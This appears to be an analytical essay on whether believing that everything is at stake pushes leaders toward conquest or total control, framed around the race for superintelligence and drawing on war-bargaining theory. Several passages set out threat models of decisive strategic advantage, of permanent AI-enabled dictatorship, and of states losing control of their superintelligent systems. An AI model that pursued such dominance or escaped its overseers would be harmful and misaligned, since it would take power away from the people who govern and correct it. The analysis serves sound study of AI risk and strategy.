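# Does believing that everything is at stake make leaders more likely to seek conquest and total control?

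## The claim and the debate it comes from

An all-or-nothing framing presents a contest as one in which the winner takes everything, the loser loses everything, and the result is permanent. Some writers on war and on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that leaders who accept this framing become more likely to seek conquest abroad and total control at home. The strongest short version of the claim is that a regime that would not normally risk conquest might do so if it thought the next few years would permanently settle who rules.

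The claim is about leaders who come to want conquest or total control because they believe everything is at stake. It would explain why a cautious government, content with its borders, might turn to conquest if its leaders concluded that caution now would mean subjection later, with no second chance. A ruler who has wanted an empire since his youth needs no such explanation. The same reasoning applies to politics at home. If defeat would be final, leaders may start to see an opposition party or an independent court as a weakness the country can't risk, which gives them a reason to remove it even if they take no pleasure in power.

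Part of this is an old idea in the study of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that analysts since Thucydides have counted uneven growth between states, and the resulting shifts of power, among the causes of war. Such a shift can lead to preventive war, which a state starts because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. The paper adds that states have fought such wars before when they feared a decisive gain by a rival, citing among others the political scientist Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000). The shift that people now predict from AI is far larger than any Copeland considered, and most of the current debate is about that shift.

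### The dispute over China

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Most people who expect it think it will follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. They reason that once AI systems can do AI research, each generation will help build the next, and progress could speed up sharply, which writers in the field call an intelligence explosion.

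The other term a newcomer needs is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. An ordinary technological lead, such as one in submarines or stealth aircraft, falls well short of this. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare the only state with superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

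The term owes much of its use in AI policy to *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Pimpale reports in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that people across the technology industry and government read the essay widely, and that Ivanka Trump publicly recommended it. Aschenbrenner argues that in an intelligence explosion, where AI speeds up its own progress, a lead of a few months could become the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly better ones. The leader could then use those systems for military research and complete decades of weapons development in a few years. To illustrate the value of a technological lead, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths. He thinks a lead of two or three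 years in superintelligence might be worth as much. He even expects it to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the leader could find the other side's submarines and mobile launchers and shoot down any remaining missiles.

Aschenbrenner also expects that superintelligence could make a dictator's rule permanent. Past dictatorships fell to coups, revolts and lost wars, but a dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient machines, and whose surveillance reached every citizen, would have little to fear from any of these. In Aschenbrenner's account, world conquest and total control at home are therefore both possible, and either could last forever. He concludes that the democracies must build superintelligence first, with a lead of perhaps two years, and should then offer China a deal. China would accept limits on the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise that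 nobody would interfere in its affairs.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this family of views the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). They observe that it depends on an assumption many experts reject, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. If that assumption is wrong, the race may have no human winner.

Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, attacked a different part of the case. He collected statements by Aschenbrenner, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Senator Ted Cruz and others on why America must win, and found that they mixed three separate fears. The first is that China would overthrow and control the American government, perhaps while taking over the world. The second is that China would grow so rich and admired that other countries would copy its institutions, as many now adopt America's way of life because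 of its prestige. The third is that China would make its own regime impossible to overthrow, whereas an America in the lead could topple it. Panickssery argued against the fear of conquest, which he thinks has no basis. He cites China's single foreign military base against more than 700 American ones, its lower military spending as a share of GDP, and its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Readers replied by pointing to Taiwan, Tibet and China's wars with its neighbours, and one remarked that a state that attacks only its neighbours can still conquer much of the world by taking one after another.

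The fear about overthrowing the Chinese regime deserved more attention than it got in that exchange. In what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures frighten another into arming, and both end up less safe. American writers who describe an AI lead as a chance to topple the Chinese government, or to dictate terms to it, give Beijing a reason to see the contest as all-or-nothing even if it has never wanted to rule anyone else. Panickssery comes close to this point when he says that, for anyone who wants the Chinese government overthrown, one drawback of losing the race is that the government may be able to defend itself. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal has the same difficulty, because the Chinese leadership would have to trust a promise of non-interference from a rival it could no longer resist.

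### Opportunity and motive

Panickssery later added a counterargument to his own post. A European in 1895 might have dismissed American industrial growth because the United States had almost no army and had barely left its own continent, and soon afterwards found the Americans dismantling his empire. Perhaps rich and powerful countries turn aggressive even if they looked peaceful before, and China has kept its ambitions small only because it lacked a navy. Panickssery notes that such an argument has to rest on a general view of human nature and government, since China's own record cannot settle the question.

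One reader of the post went further, arguing that China would obviously take over the world if it had a monopoly on superintelligence and could do so easily, with almost no losses and near certainty of success. A second reader held that countries generally use decisive military advantages when they have them. Panickssery replied that the United States had not done so against the Soviet Union when it alone had the atomic bomb, though he doubted how decisive that advantage was. The second reader had set that example aside for much the same reason. The second reader also saw an argument for the opposite view, that if China were first to build safe AGI, it would have nearly everything it could want and would leave other peoples alone if it cared about them even slightly.

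All of these remarks are about opportunity. An overwhelming advantage makes domination so easy that a state might pursue it without wanting it very much, or without having wanted it before. In its strongest short form, the claim is about motive. It says that belief in all-or-nothing stakes gives leaders a reason to fight for supremacy while fighting would still bring heavy losses and the outcome is uncertain. The two arguments are easy to confuse because in both a peaceful country turns aggressive, and because people use the same forecasts about superintelligence to support both.

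The opportunity and motive explanations make different predictions. If opportunity matters, the danger comes from the winner after the breakthrough, when rivals can no longer hit back. The danger comes earlier if motive matters, and it comes from anyone still in the contest, including a state that is falling behind and has no prospect of easy conquest. Suppose that China were two years behind the United States and believed that the gap would soon become permanent. We couldn't predict what China would do from the reader's remark about a near-effortless monopoly, but the motive claim would give us reason to worry.

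The distinction also changes what can be concluded from China's record. One commenter objected to Panickssery that restraint had served China very well for decades, so a purely self-interested leadership would have behaved in much the same way. That seems right. The motive claim concerns regimes that do not normally risk conquest, so evidence of a peaceful past neither supports nor refutes it. The relevant evidence is how governments behave once they believe that everything is at stake.

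Bostrom himself thought that people often decline an opportunity of this kind. In *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of one chapter of Bostrom's book in the magazine Dialogue, Walker writes that human considerations kept the United States from using its nuclear lead to set up a single world power in the 1940s. One consideration he mentions is that people dislike staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. An all-or-nothing framing weakens the reason for this caution, because someone who expects to lose all his capital by doing nothing can't protect it by refusing the bet.

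Explicit versions of the motive claim are easy to find in writing about AI. Aschenbrenner wrote in a 2024 footnote that there will be a limited window before one side pulls irreversibly ahead, and a large incentive to disable the enemy's computing clusters before it closes. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* has a harsher version, in which the threat of mutual destruction stops deterring leaders if they regard the loss of sovereignty as worse than nuclear war. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) predicts that sabotage between racing powers would probably grow into a catastrophic war because the participants see the stakes as existential. The motive claim can also apply to democracies. *Please don't win the AI race* imagines a future in which the US Congress decides to back an ultimatum to China with a pre-emptive nuclear strike, preferring the risk of nuclear war to life under totalitarian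 AI.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, is more careful than these assertions and scenarios. It sets out the variables that push a state towards preventive attack. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, lists them from another version of the paper: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well the means of stopping it would work, the costs of those means, and how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is. On this analysis, the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first mover's lead will last. Leaders who believe this see the stakes as close to all-or-nothing, and it is their belief that raises the odds of attack.

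The same analysis also gives reason for caution about the conclusion. The abstract of RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and an attack to be more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This second finding falls on both sides of the distinction drawn above, because a state that holds the monopoly has the opportunity to strike but would do so out of fear of what happens when the monopoly ends. The paper also relies on theory and scenarios, since nobody has yet faced the decision.

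RAND has come a little closer to observing behaviour, in a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. Their willingness to bypass those processes bears at least a slight resemblance to the domestic half of the claim. But nobody assigned the participants their beliefs, and people who are already hawkish may be more inclined to think that the first mover wins.

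The dispute therefore contains three questions, and a person can answer them in any combination.

Aschenbrenner thinks the stakes are that high. But according to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead before its holder can use it.

It is unclear whether leaders believe that the stakes are that high. Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which may express a conviction or only a slogan. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which they give as one reason to doubt that a preventive war will happen. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an earlier round of the same forum dispute, guessed that the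 American elite contains more people who take superintelligence seriously than China's does, but admitted that China's government is opaque. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Whether the belief changes what leaders want to do is the hardest of the three questions to answer from the record. A leader who believes that everything is at stake and then reaches for conquest may have wanted it all along, and we could only tell by knowing what he wanted before he came to believe it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they say either might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage,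 especially if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way on the other side.

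## What an all-or-nothing framing says, and which motives it might produce

People who say that everything is at stake usually claim that the prize is enormous, that rivals cannot share it, that the result will be permanent, that little time remains, and that their own side's actions can decide the outcome. Before the First World War, the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi expressed much of this in a chapter title, "World Power or Downfall". Stalin made the claim about time in 1931, when he said the Soviet Union had ten years to catch up with countries that would otherwise crush it. Aschenbrenner's case for racing to superintelligence includes all five claims, although his offer to share the peaceful benefits with China weakens the claim that rivals cannot share the prize.

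Any of the five can be false while the others are true, and high stakes alone don't make a contest all-or-nothing. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that will kill everyone in ten years unless someone deflects it. The stakes are extremely high, the result would be permanent, and one determined government might be able to save the world. But either every country survives or none does, so no government gains anything by conquering its neighbours first. Governments might still quarrel over who pays. One might also claim emergency powers to get the interceptor built on time, which suggests that the claim about total control at home doesn't require a rival, although the claim about conquest does.

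A presidential election is not all-or-nothing, because the loser keeps his liberty, his party and the right to run again. This is true even though only one candidate can win and the parties may disagree about matters of great importance. But if the loser's supporters come to believe that the winner will abolish elections, the contest becomes all-or-nothing for them, even though the voting rules have not changed.

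A succession struggle is all-or-nothing when the winner kills the losers. For much of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, the sons of an Ottoman sultan could expect such a struggle. Mehmed III had nineteen brothers strangled when he took the throne in 1595. Where several brothers were old enough to fight, only one could win, the result was permanent, and each might win by moving faster than the others. Even a prince who would have preferred a quiet life in the provinces had to fight, because only the son who took the throne would be safe.

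The shortage of time matters because it removes the option of waiting. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains this with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. A man who likes venison and trusts his companions will normally stay at his post. If missing one meal means starvation, he is likely to chase the rabbit, even though his tastes and his trust in the others haven't changed. In Jervis's account, states that can survive a surprise attack or a broken agreement are like well-fed hunters and can wait to see what the other side does.

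When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two groups could have disagreed about the programme even if they had agreed completely about Soviet intentions.

Leaders may also overlook the possibility of sharing. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered neither country building, which would have saved both the money.

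The other four assertions give a leader no reason to fight for supremacy unless the leader also believes that their own action can decide the outcome. For example, the leader of a small country might be convinced that the contest between China and the United States will settle the country's fate forever. That leader would have reason to look for a protector or a guarantee, but no reason to attempt world conquest.

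### Ambition, fear and control at home

Here, "stakes" means how much more the person deciding values winning than losing. Stakes can be high because victory looks wonderful or because defeat looks terrible. An all-or-nothing framing combines both views, so it can appeal to both ambitious and frightened leaders.

An expansionist motive is a wish to control other states or their territory, whether from ambition or from fear. A totalitarian motive is a wish to remove every independent source of power inside one's own society, including courts, churches, newspapers and rival parties. Either can occur without the other. Nineteenth-century Britain conquered a large part of Africa and Asia while keeping opposition parties and independent courts at home and giving more men the vote. Enver Hoxha's Albania had one party and a feared secret police, and banned all religion in 1967. It conquered no other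 country, and built concrete bunkers throughout its own because it feared invasion. Evidence that all-or-nothing beliefs lead to wars of conquest therefore doesn't show that they lead to total control at home, or vice versa.

Some cases fall between the two. Metternich, the Austrian statesman, claimed a right to supervise the governments of the Italian states, arguing that their internal mistakes might disturb Austria. He wanted to control their politics without necessarily annexing their land. Jervis traces this to Austria's position. It had strong neighbours, and a revolution abroad could encourage one at home. Britain, protected by the sea and a stable political system, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions.

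The political scientist Charles Glaser separates two reasons for expansion. What he calls a greedy state wants to expand even if nobody threatens it, while a security-seeking state wants only to keep what it has. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) preferred the label "not-greedy" to the usual "status quo", because a state that is content with its borders may still start a war if it thinks its security requires one. The terms "fearful expansion" and "greedy expansion" follow the same division. A leader pursues fearful expansion because he thinks only supremacy is safe, and greedy expansion for the rewards of conquest, which he may want even when he feels safe.

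Many states are probably both greedy and insecure. Glaser argues that earlier models of conflict had overlooked the insecure greedy state, and he treats both greed and insecurity as matters of degree. The two can also reinforce each other. A government that is bad at examining its own policy may justify its conquests as self-defence and then come to believe the justification. Or its conquests may provoke its neighbours into an alliance that puts it in real danger, and its leaders may not notice that they caused the danger.

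The claim that all-or-nothing beliefs make leaders more aggressive is mainly about expansion driven by fear, because fear gives a cautious regime a reason to fight even if it finds conquest no more attractive than before. The framing could also encourage greed, since a leader who never thought about ruling the world might start to once advisers tell him it is possible. However, that would be hard to distinguish from the effect of opportunity.

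### Dominance as the safest position

John Mearsheimer's offensive realism is the best-known version of the view that fear alone is enough to make great powers seek dominance. *Can China Rise Peacefully?* starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some capacity to attack, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states put survival first, and they are reasonably good at pursuing it. Mearsheimer concludes that the most powerful states try to dominate their own region and to stop any rival from dominating another. The United States did this in the Western Hemisphere, and he expects a stronger China to attempt it in Asia.

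In this theory, a great power can seek hegemony without enjoying rule over others. Its leaders can't know how much power will be enough in ten or twenty years, so the safest course is to "achieve hegemony now", as Mearsheimer puts it in a passage Gowan quotes in *A Calculus of Power*. Mearsheimer considers domination of the whole world close to impossible. According to Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, the one exception is a state that could devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to put a state in nearly that position.

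Defensive realists, most prominently Kenneth Waltz, also begin with frightened states in a world without a government. They expect states to stop well short of hegemony where geography or technology favours the defender, as The National Interest's *The Best Defense* explains. Snyder was puzzled that the two schools reach such different conclusions, because Waltz would accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's assumptions. He argues that Mearsheimer also assumes, without saying so, that great powers value security much more highly than Waltz's states do. For Waltz, each addition to a country's security is worth less than the one before, so at some point the government would rather spend the money on something else.

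Slenzok (2025) argues in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* that Mearsheimer's theory works only if leaders place an absolute value on security, not just a very high one. He thinks few leaders do. A leader whose country is about as secure as Turkey has much less to fear than one whose country depends on allies, as the Baltic states do, and may reasonably decide that this level of security is enough.

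The all-or-nothing framing supplies the premise that Snyder and Slenzok find missing. If leaders believe that every country except the winner will be permanently subjugated, being as secure as Turkey is worth little more to them than being as secure as Estonia. Gaining power short of supremacy only delays subjugation, so the last step is worth more to them than all the earlier ones. One can therefore reject Mearsheimer's account of ordinary politics between great powers and still expect leaders with this belief to behave as he predicts. Because the claim about motives covers only these leaders, it is narrower than offensive realism and, I think, easier to defend.

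Reaching for supremacy may still be unwise. Slenzok distinguishes holding hegemony from bidding for it. Of the five bids that Mearsheimer discusses, four failed: those of Napoleonic France, of Germany under Wilhelm II and again under Hitler, and of Japan in the 1930s and 1940s. Most ended in the ruin of the state that made them. The fifth, by the United States, succeeded against unusually weak neighbours. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers expand only when they stand to gain more than they would lose, and otherwise wait for a better moment. But a leader who thinks that time is short cannot wait, so he may bid for hegemony at odds that those states would refuse.

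### What conduct can reveal about motive

Suppose two leaders have equally strong armies. One wants his neighbours' land, while the other wants only to survive but believes that nothing short of supremacy will keep his country safe. Both will build up their forces, try to split opposing alliances and attack when the odds look good enough. An observer who sees only these actions cannot tell the two leaders apart. Snyder says much the same of the world Mearsheimer describes, where expansion for security may be "virtually indistinguishable from pure aggrandizement". He adds that seizing territory differs from buying weapons because it takes something from someone else, and the victims have good reason to expect further seizures.

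A frightened leader may not stop expanding once he has a comfortable buffer around his borders, because each new territory may need protection too. Jervis cites the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that every few years he found a new region that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

The same difficulty affects historical arguments. Some historians argue that Germany wanted to expand in 1914 and deliberately provoked the war. Glaser observes that this would not refute an explanation based on fear, because a critic would also have to show that insecurity was not why Germany wanted war. So a war of conquest is poor evidence that a government was ambitious before it came to believe that everything was at stake.

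A serious objection is that the two leaders behave alike only while the frightened one stays frightened. If his rivals could convince him that he was safe, he would lose his reason for conquest, but the greedy leader would still have one. Glaser stresses this difference in *Fear Factor* (2024), noting that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, whereas with an insecure state policymakers also have to worry about making its fear worse. His article in GW Research (2011), a magazine of George Washington University, describes how a state can reveal its motives. If another state makes a cooperative offer, a state that would otherwise have armed out of fear can show that it isn't greedy by responding in kind.

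Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, argues that states cannot meaningfully signal their intentions. He adds that because rivals sometimes act recklessly, even a rational, security-seeking government should try to become much stronger than they are and treat preventive war as a serious option. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. Selim I had his brother Korkud executed in 1513, although Korkud had already accepted him as sultan.

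Slenzok replies that states can know something about each other's intentions without being certain of them. Canadians cannot be sure that the United States won't invade, but they have good grounds for thinking that it won't. Mearsheimer himself assumes that rational states take account of one another's preferences, which they could hardly do if they knew nothing about them. For ordinary rivalries, Slenzok's argument seems better, because governments do learn something about each other and most can survive being wrong.

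An all-or-nothing belief makes reassurance much harder. If one broken promise would mean permanent subjection, a leader may refuse to rely on a promise that he considers 90 percent likely to hold. And if he thinks the contest will be over in two years, states have little time to build trust through a series of small, reciprocated concessions. Those concessions could also help show whether a state is fearful or greedy, which is hard to tell when the belief makes a fearful state act like a greedy one.

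Reassurance can also work by making defeat less terrible, without relying on promises of good behaviour. Jervis gives the example of white Rhodesians in the 1970s, who might all have been willing to stay if most of the others stayed. If there was going to be an exodus, each wanted to leave early, before property prices collapsed. A proposed guarantee of fair payment to anyone who left would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have needed to hurry. Better defences could have a similar effect between states. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) recounts Jervis's view that how severe the security dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A country that can reliably defend itself does not need supremacy to be safe, whatever its rivals intend.

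### Leaders who gamble to save themselves

A leader may also start or prolong a war because everything is at stake for him personally. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) examines how citizens can control a head of state who knows much more than they do about a foreign intervention. Voters who cannot tell whether a war was a good idea may judge the leader by its result, and a leader who already expects to lose office then has little to lose by escalating.

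Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that the gamble can make sense even if nobody has secret information. In their model, the leader cares only about staying in office, and he stays if more than half of the $n$ people whose support he needs still back him after the conflict. If each backs him with probability $s$, his chance of staying in office is roughly $\Phi[\sqrt{n}(s - 1/2)]$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A better outcome raises $s$. The resulting curve is S-shaped, so an improvement matters most when he is near the threshold for keeping his job.

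In an example with 200 supporters, the probability that each one backs the leader equals the share of the disputed prize that the country wins. A leader heading for a share of 0.4 has about an 8 percent chance of staying in office. If he adopts a reckless strategy with equal chances of ending at 0.2 or 0.6, his country's average share is still 0.4, but his chance of staying in office rises to about 46 percent. A leader heading for 0.6 already has a 92 percent chance, and a gamble of the same size would cut it to about 54 percent. Only the first leader gambles, although neither has any special taste for risk.

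Goemans and Fey apply the model to Germany at the end of 1916. In their account, Germany's political leaders were so desperate for a peace that would satisfy their supporters at home that they launched unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing this would probably bring the United States into the war. *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders whom the public can credibly link to the decision to go to war are significantly more likely than other leaders to be punished at home if they fail to win.

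A leader gambling for his own survival can look, from abroad, just like one who fears for his country, and he has an obvious reason to tell the public that the nation's existence is at stake. But the two would accept different offers. A settlement that left the country safe but removed the leader from office would satisfy the one who feared for his country and be useless to the one trying to save himself. Safe exile and a pension might tempt the leader trying to save himself, but would do nothing for one who believed his country was about to lose its independence for good.

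## When higher stakes make conquest a rational gamble

Consider a leader who can attack a rival now or wait. He values winning at $V$, losing at $L$ and the ruin of both countries at $D$. If he attacks, he wins with probability $p$ and brings on mutual ruin with probability $r$. He also pays other costs $c$, such as dead soldiers and lost trade, whatever the result. If he waits, he may still come out on top, with probability $q$, because the rival stumbles. Otherwise he loses. On average, attack pays when

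$$(p - q)(V - L) - r(L - D) - c > 0.$$

The first term is the increase in the leader's chance of winning, multiplied by the stakes. The second is the risk of ruin, multiplied by how much worse ruin would be than defeat. Nuclear deterrence works through the second term.

Suppose that $V = 100$, $D = -400$, $q = 0.4$, $r = 0.1$ and $c = 5$. The cases in the table differ only in how bad defeat looks and how likely an attack is to succeed.

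| The leader's beliefs | Change in odds | Risk of ruin | Other costs | Net value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat is bearable ($L = 0$), $p = 0.6$ | +20 | −40 | −5 | −25, so he waits |
| Defeat is as bad as ruin ($L = -400$), $p = 0.6$ | +100 | 0 | −5 | +95, so he attacks |
| Defeat is as bad as ruin ($L = -400$), $p = 0.3$ | −50 | 0 | −5 | −55, so he waits |

In the first row the leader waits, although attacking would raise his chance of victory from 40 to 60 percent. The only change in the second row is that he believes defeat would be as bad as ruin. The armies, the destructiveness of war and his desire for victory stay the same. He would attack even if he thought defeat less bad than that, because with these odds he attacks once defeat looks worse than about −83, roughly a fifth of the way to ruin.

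The third row shows that high stakes alone do not make attacking rational. If the leader thinks defeat is no worse than ruin, the risk of ruin and the other harms of attacking can never be reasons to attack, so attacking can be worthwhile only if it improves his chance of winning. With $p = 0.3$, his fear makes no difference, because the result is −55 whether or not he finds defeat bearable. Attacking leaves his chance of defeat at 60 percent and exchanges a 10 percent chance of victory for a 10 percent chance of ruin. The rule fails only for someone who thinks defeat is worse than ruin, since for him the risk of ruin counts in favour of war. This "Better dead than Red" attitude also turns up in AI strategy.

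Unlike ambition, fear can also stop the threat of ruin from deterring a leader. An ambitious leader who finds defeat bearable but values victory at 500 has stakes exactly as high as those of the frightened leader in the second row. Attacking is worth +55 to him, so he attacks too. But if his rival can raise the risk of ruin from 10 to 30 percent while the chance of victory stays at 60 percent, the value of attacking falls to −25 and he waits. For the frightened leader, it stays at +95, because he expects defeat to be as bad as ruin.

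The frightened leader also needs much less persuading to attack. He has to think that attacking improves his chance of winning by just over one percentage point, compared with more than 45 points for the leader who finds defeat bearable. No general staff can estimate the odds of a war that precisely, so a slightly optimistic briefing could be enough to make him attack.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe a state that reasons this way about superintelligence. Because it puts its own survival first, it considers being at an adversary's mercy as bad as human extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one and then either lose control of it or dominate everyone else. Since it rates all these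 outcomes as equally bad, it builds the superintelligence. The same probabilities would favour holding back if China would keep control and the United States rated Chinese dominance less than half as bad as extinction.

### The settlement both sides should prefer

The discussion so far has considered only whether the leader attacks or waits, but in practice he could also negotiate. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that most explanations of war don't show why he wouldn't. War destroys lives and resources, and the two sides could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand to divide the prize roughly as they expect fighting would.

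In Fearon's example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth an average of $30 to each, and both do better under any split that gives each more than $30. So even if a leader thinks the benefits of fighting exceed the costs, a settlement could still leave him better off.

Higher stakes make the puzzle harder. Suppose a reliable settlement is worth 50 to the leader, half the value of victory. If he finds defeat bearable, waiting is worth 40 and attacking 15, so the settlement improves on his best alternative by 10. If he thinks defeat is as bad as ruin, waiting is worth −200 and attacking −105, so the settlement improves on his best alternative by 155. A leader who believes that everything is at stake should therefore be unusually eager for a compromise. Anyone who claims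 that this belief leads to conquest has to explain why he would not get one.

Fearon's result depends on leaders not liking to gamble for its own sake. He suggests that Hitler may have been an exception, and compares a leader who likes gambling to a compulsive gambler, who will eventually lose his country. The frightened leader in the table doesn't like gambling, but attacks because waiting is a gamble with worse odds.

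Negotiations can fail because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has an incentive to exaggerate. A side may also be unable to prove its strength without losing some of its advantage. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not have explained to Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

High stakes make such disagreements more dangerous if the cost of war doesn't rise with them. If the prize in Fearon's example grows to $10,000 while war still costs each side $20, both prefer peace only if each gets more than $4,980. The range of acceptable settlements is now a tiny part of the prize. When the prize was $100, both sides had to think their chance of winning was above 70 percent before no settlement was acceptable to both. At $10,000, anything above 50.2 percent is enough. A war that threatened to destroy most of the prize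 would widen the range again.

Fearon also points out that weapons that favour the attacker can make war less attractive. If they make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely, a government that cares mainly about survival will be more afraid to fight. But this caution depends on believing that peace is safe, and a leader who sees the contest as all or nothing does not believe that.

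### Prizes that nobody can divide

The two sides may be unable to settle because what they want cannot be divided. Fearon accepts this explanation in principle but doubts that it applies often. Most disputes involve several issues, and governments can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, no one seems to have proposed that the candidates alternate year by year. Fearon thinks this was because Spain would never have tolerated it. He argues that such prizes are generally indivisible because of domestic politics rather than anything in the prizes themselves.

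Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that even if the prize really is indivisible, the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. If one side would win the war with probability $p$, and fighting would destroy a fraction $d$ of the prize, war is worth $p(1 - d)$ to it and the lottery is worth $p$. The same holds for the other side, so both should prefer the lottery. Powell compares this with two firms that choose binding arbitration to save the cost of a lawsuit. Like the lottery, arbitration is useless if the loser can ignore the result and go to court anyway.

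The Ottoman princes could have drawn lots for the throne too, but they had no way to make the result binding. A loser who still had troops would have been tempted to fight on, and the winner would have had the usual reason to kill him. This is a commitment problem, which arises when a side that will be stronger later cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its strength.

### Promises that a stronger rival would break

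The same difficulty can lead to war over a prize that is easy to divide. Suppose two states share a stream of benefits each year, and one of them is weak now but will soon be strong. To prevent an attack, the weak state must offer its neighbour at least as much as the neighbour could expect from fighting today. It can give up everything this year and promise generous shares later, but both governments know it will want to renegotiate once it is strong. The neighbour will therefore count only the part of the promise that a strong state would still have reason to keep. If power will shift far and fast enough, that part plus this year's benefits is worth less than fighting, and the neighbour attacks before the shift happens.

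In Powell's version, a war destroys a fraction $d$ of the benefits and the declining state expects its chance of winning to fall by $\Delta$. If it cares enough about the future, it fights when $\Delta(1 - d) > d$. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, such a state fights when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. It would fight if it expected a fall from 60 to 30 percent, but could still settle if it expected a fall from 60 to 40.

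This condition doesn't depend on the size of the prize, because the damage from war grows in proportion to the prize. An all-or-nothing framing matters here because it implies that the shift in power will come soon and be as large as possible. Even then, the stronger state in Powell's model leaves its neighbour a share, since taking everything would require a damaging war. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage could take everything with almost no damage. A patient leader who expects to face such a rival would fight now even if war destroyed most of the prize, provided he had some chance of winning.

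Neither side needs to be greedy, or even mistaken about the other, for this to happen. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, and it may not expect an attack at all. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil. Fearon adds that a rising state can sometimes remove the danger by transferring some of the sources of its power to the declining state.

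The leader in the earlier example, who could have a settlement worth 50, may face defeat if his rival breaks it. In that case, if he finds defeat bearable, he prefers the settlement to attacking when he thinks it at least 30 percent likely to hold. If he thinks defeat as bad as ruin, the threshold rises to about 66 percent. This makes him harder to reassure, but reassurance is still possible. He should accept a promise he considers 90 percent reliable unless an attack would give him more than an 82 percent chance of victory. If his military prospects are poor, he should accept much less reliable promises.

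Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about such promises in the case of superintelligence. They assign each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. This is a version of the stag hunt, and inspections could give both states enough confidence to hold back. Fearon doubts that two states would have much trouble in a stag hunt, since they could simply talk. But the game is a stag hunt only if the payoff for racing alone is below 10. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they think that even a lone racer risks being attacked, losing control of its system and wrecking its democracy. A leader who thought those risks were small might value sole possession at well above 10, and would then want to cheat on any agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic, arguing that commitment problems create a significant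 risk of war before any state builds superintelligence.

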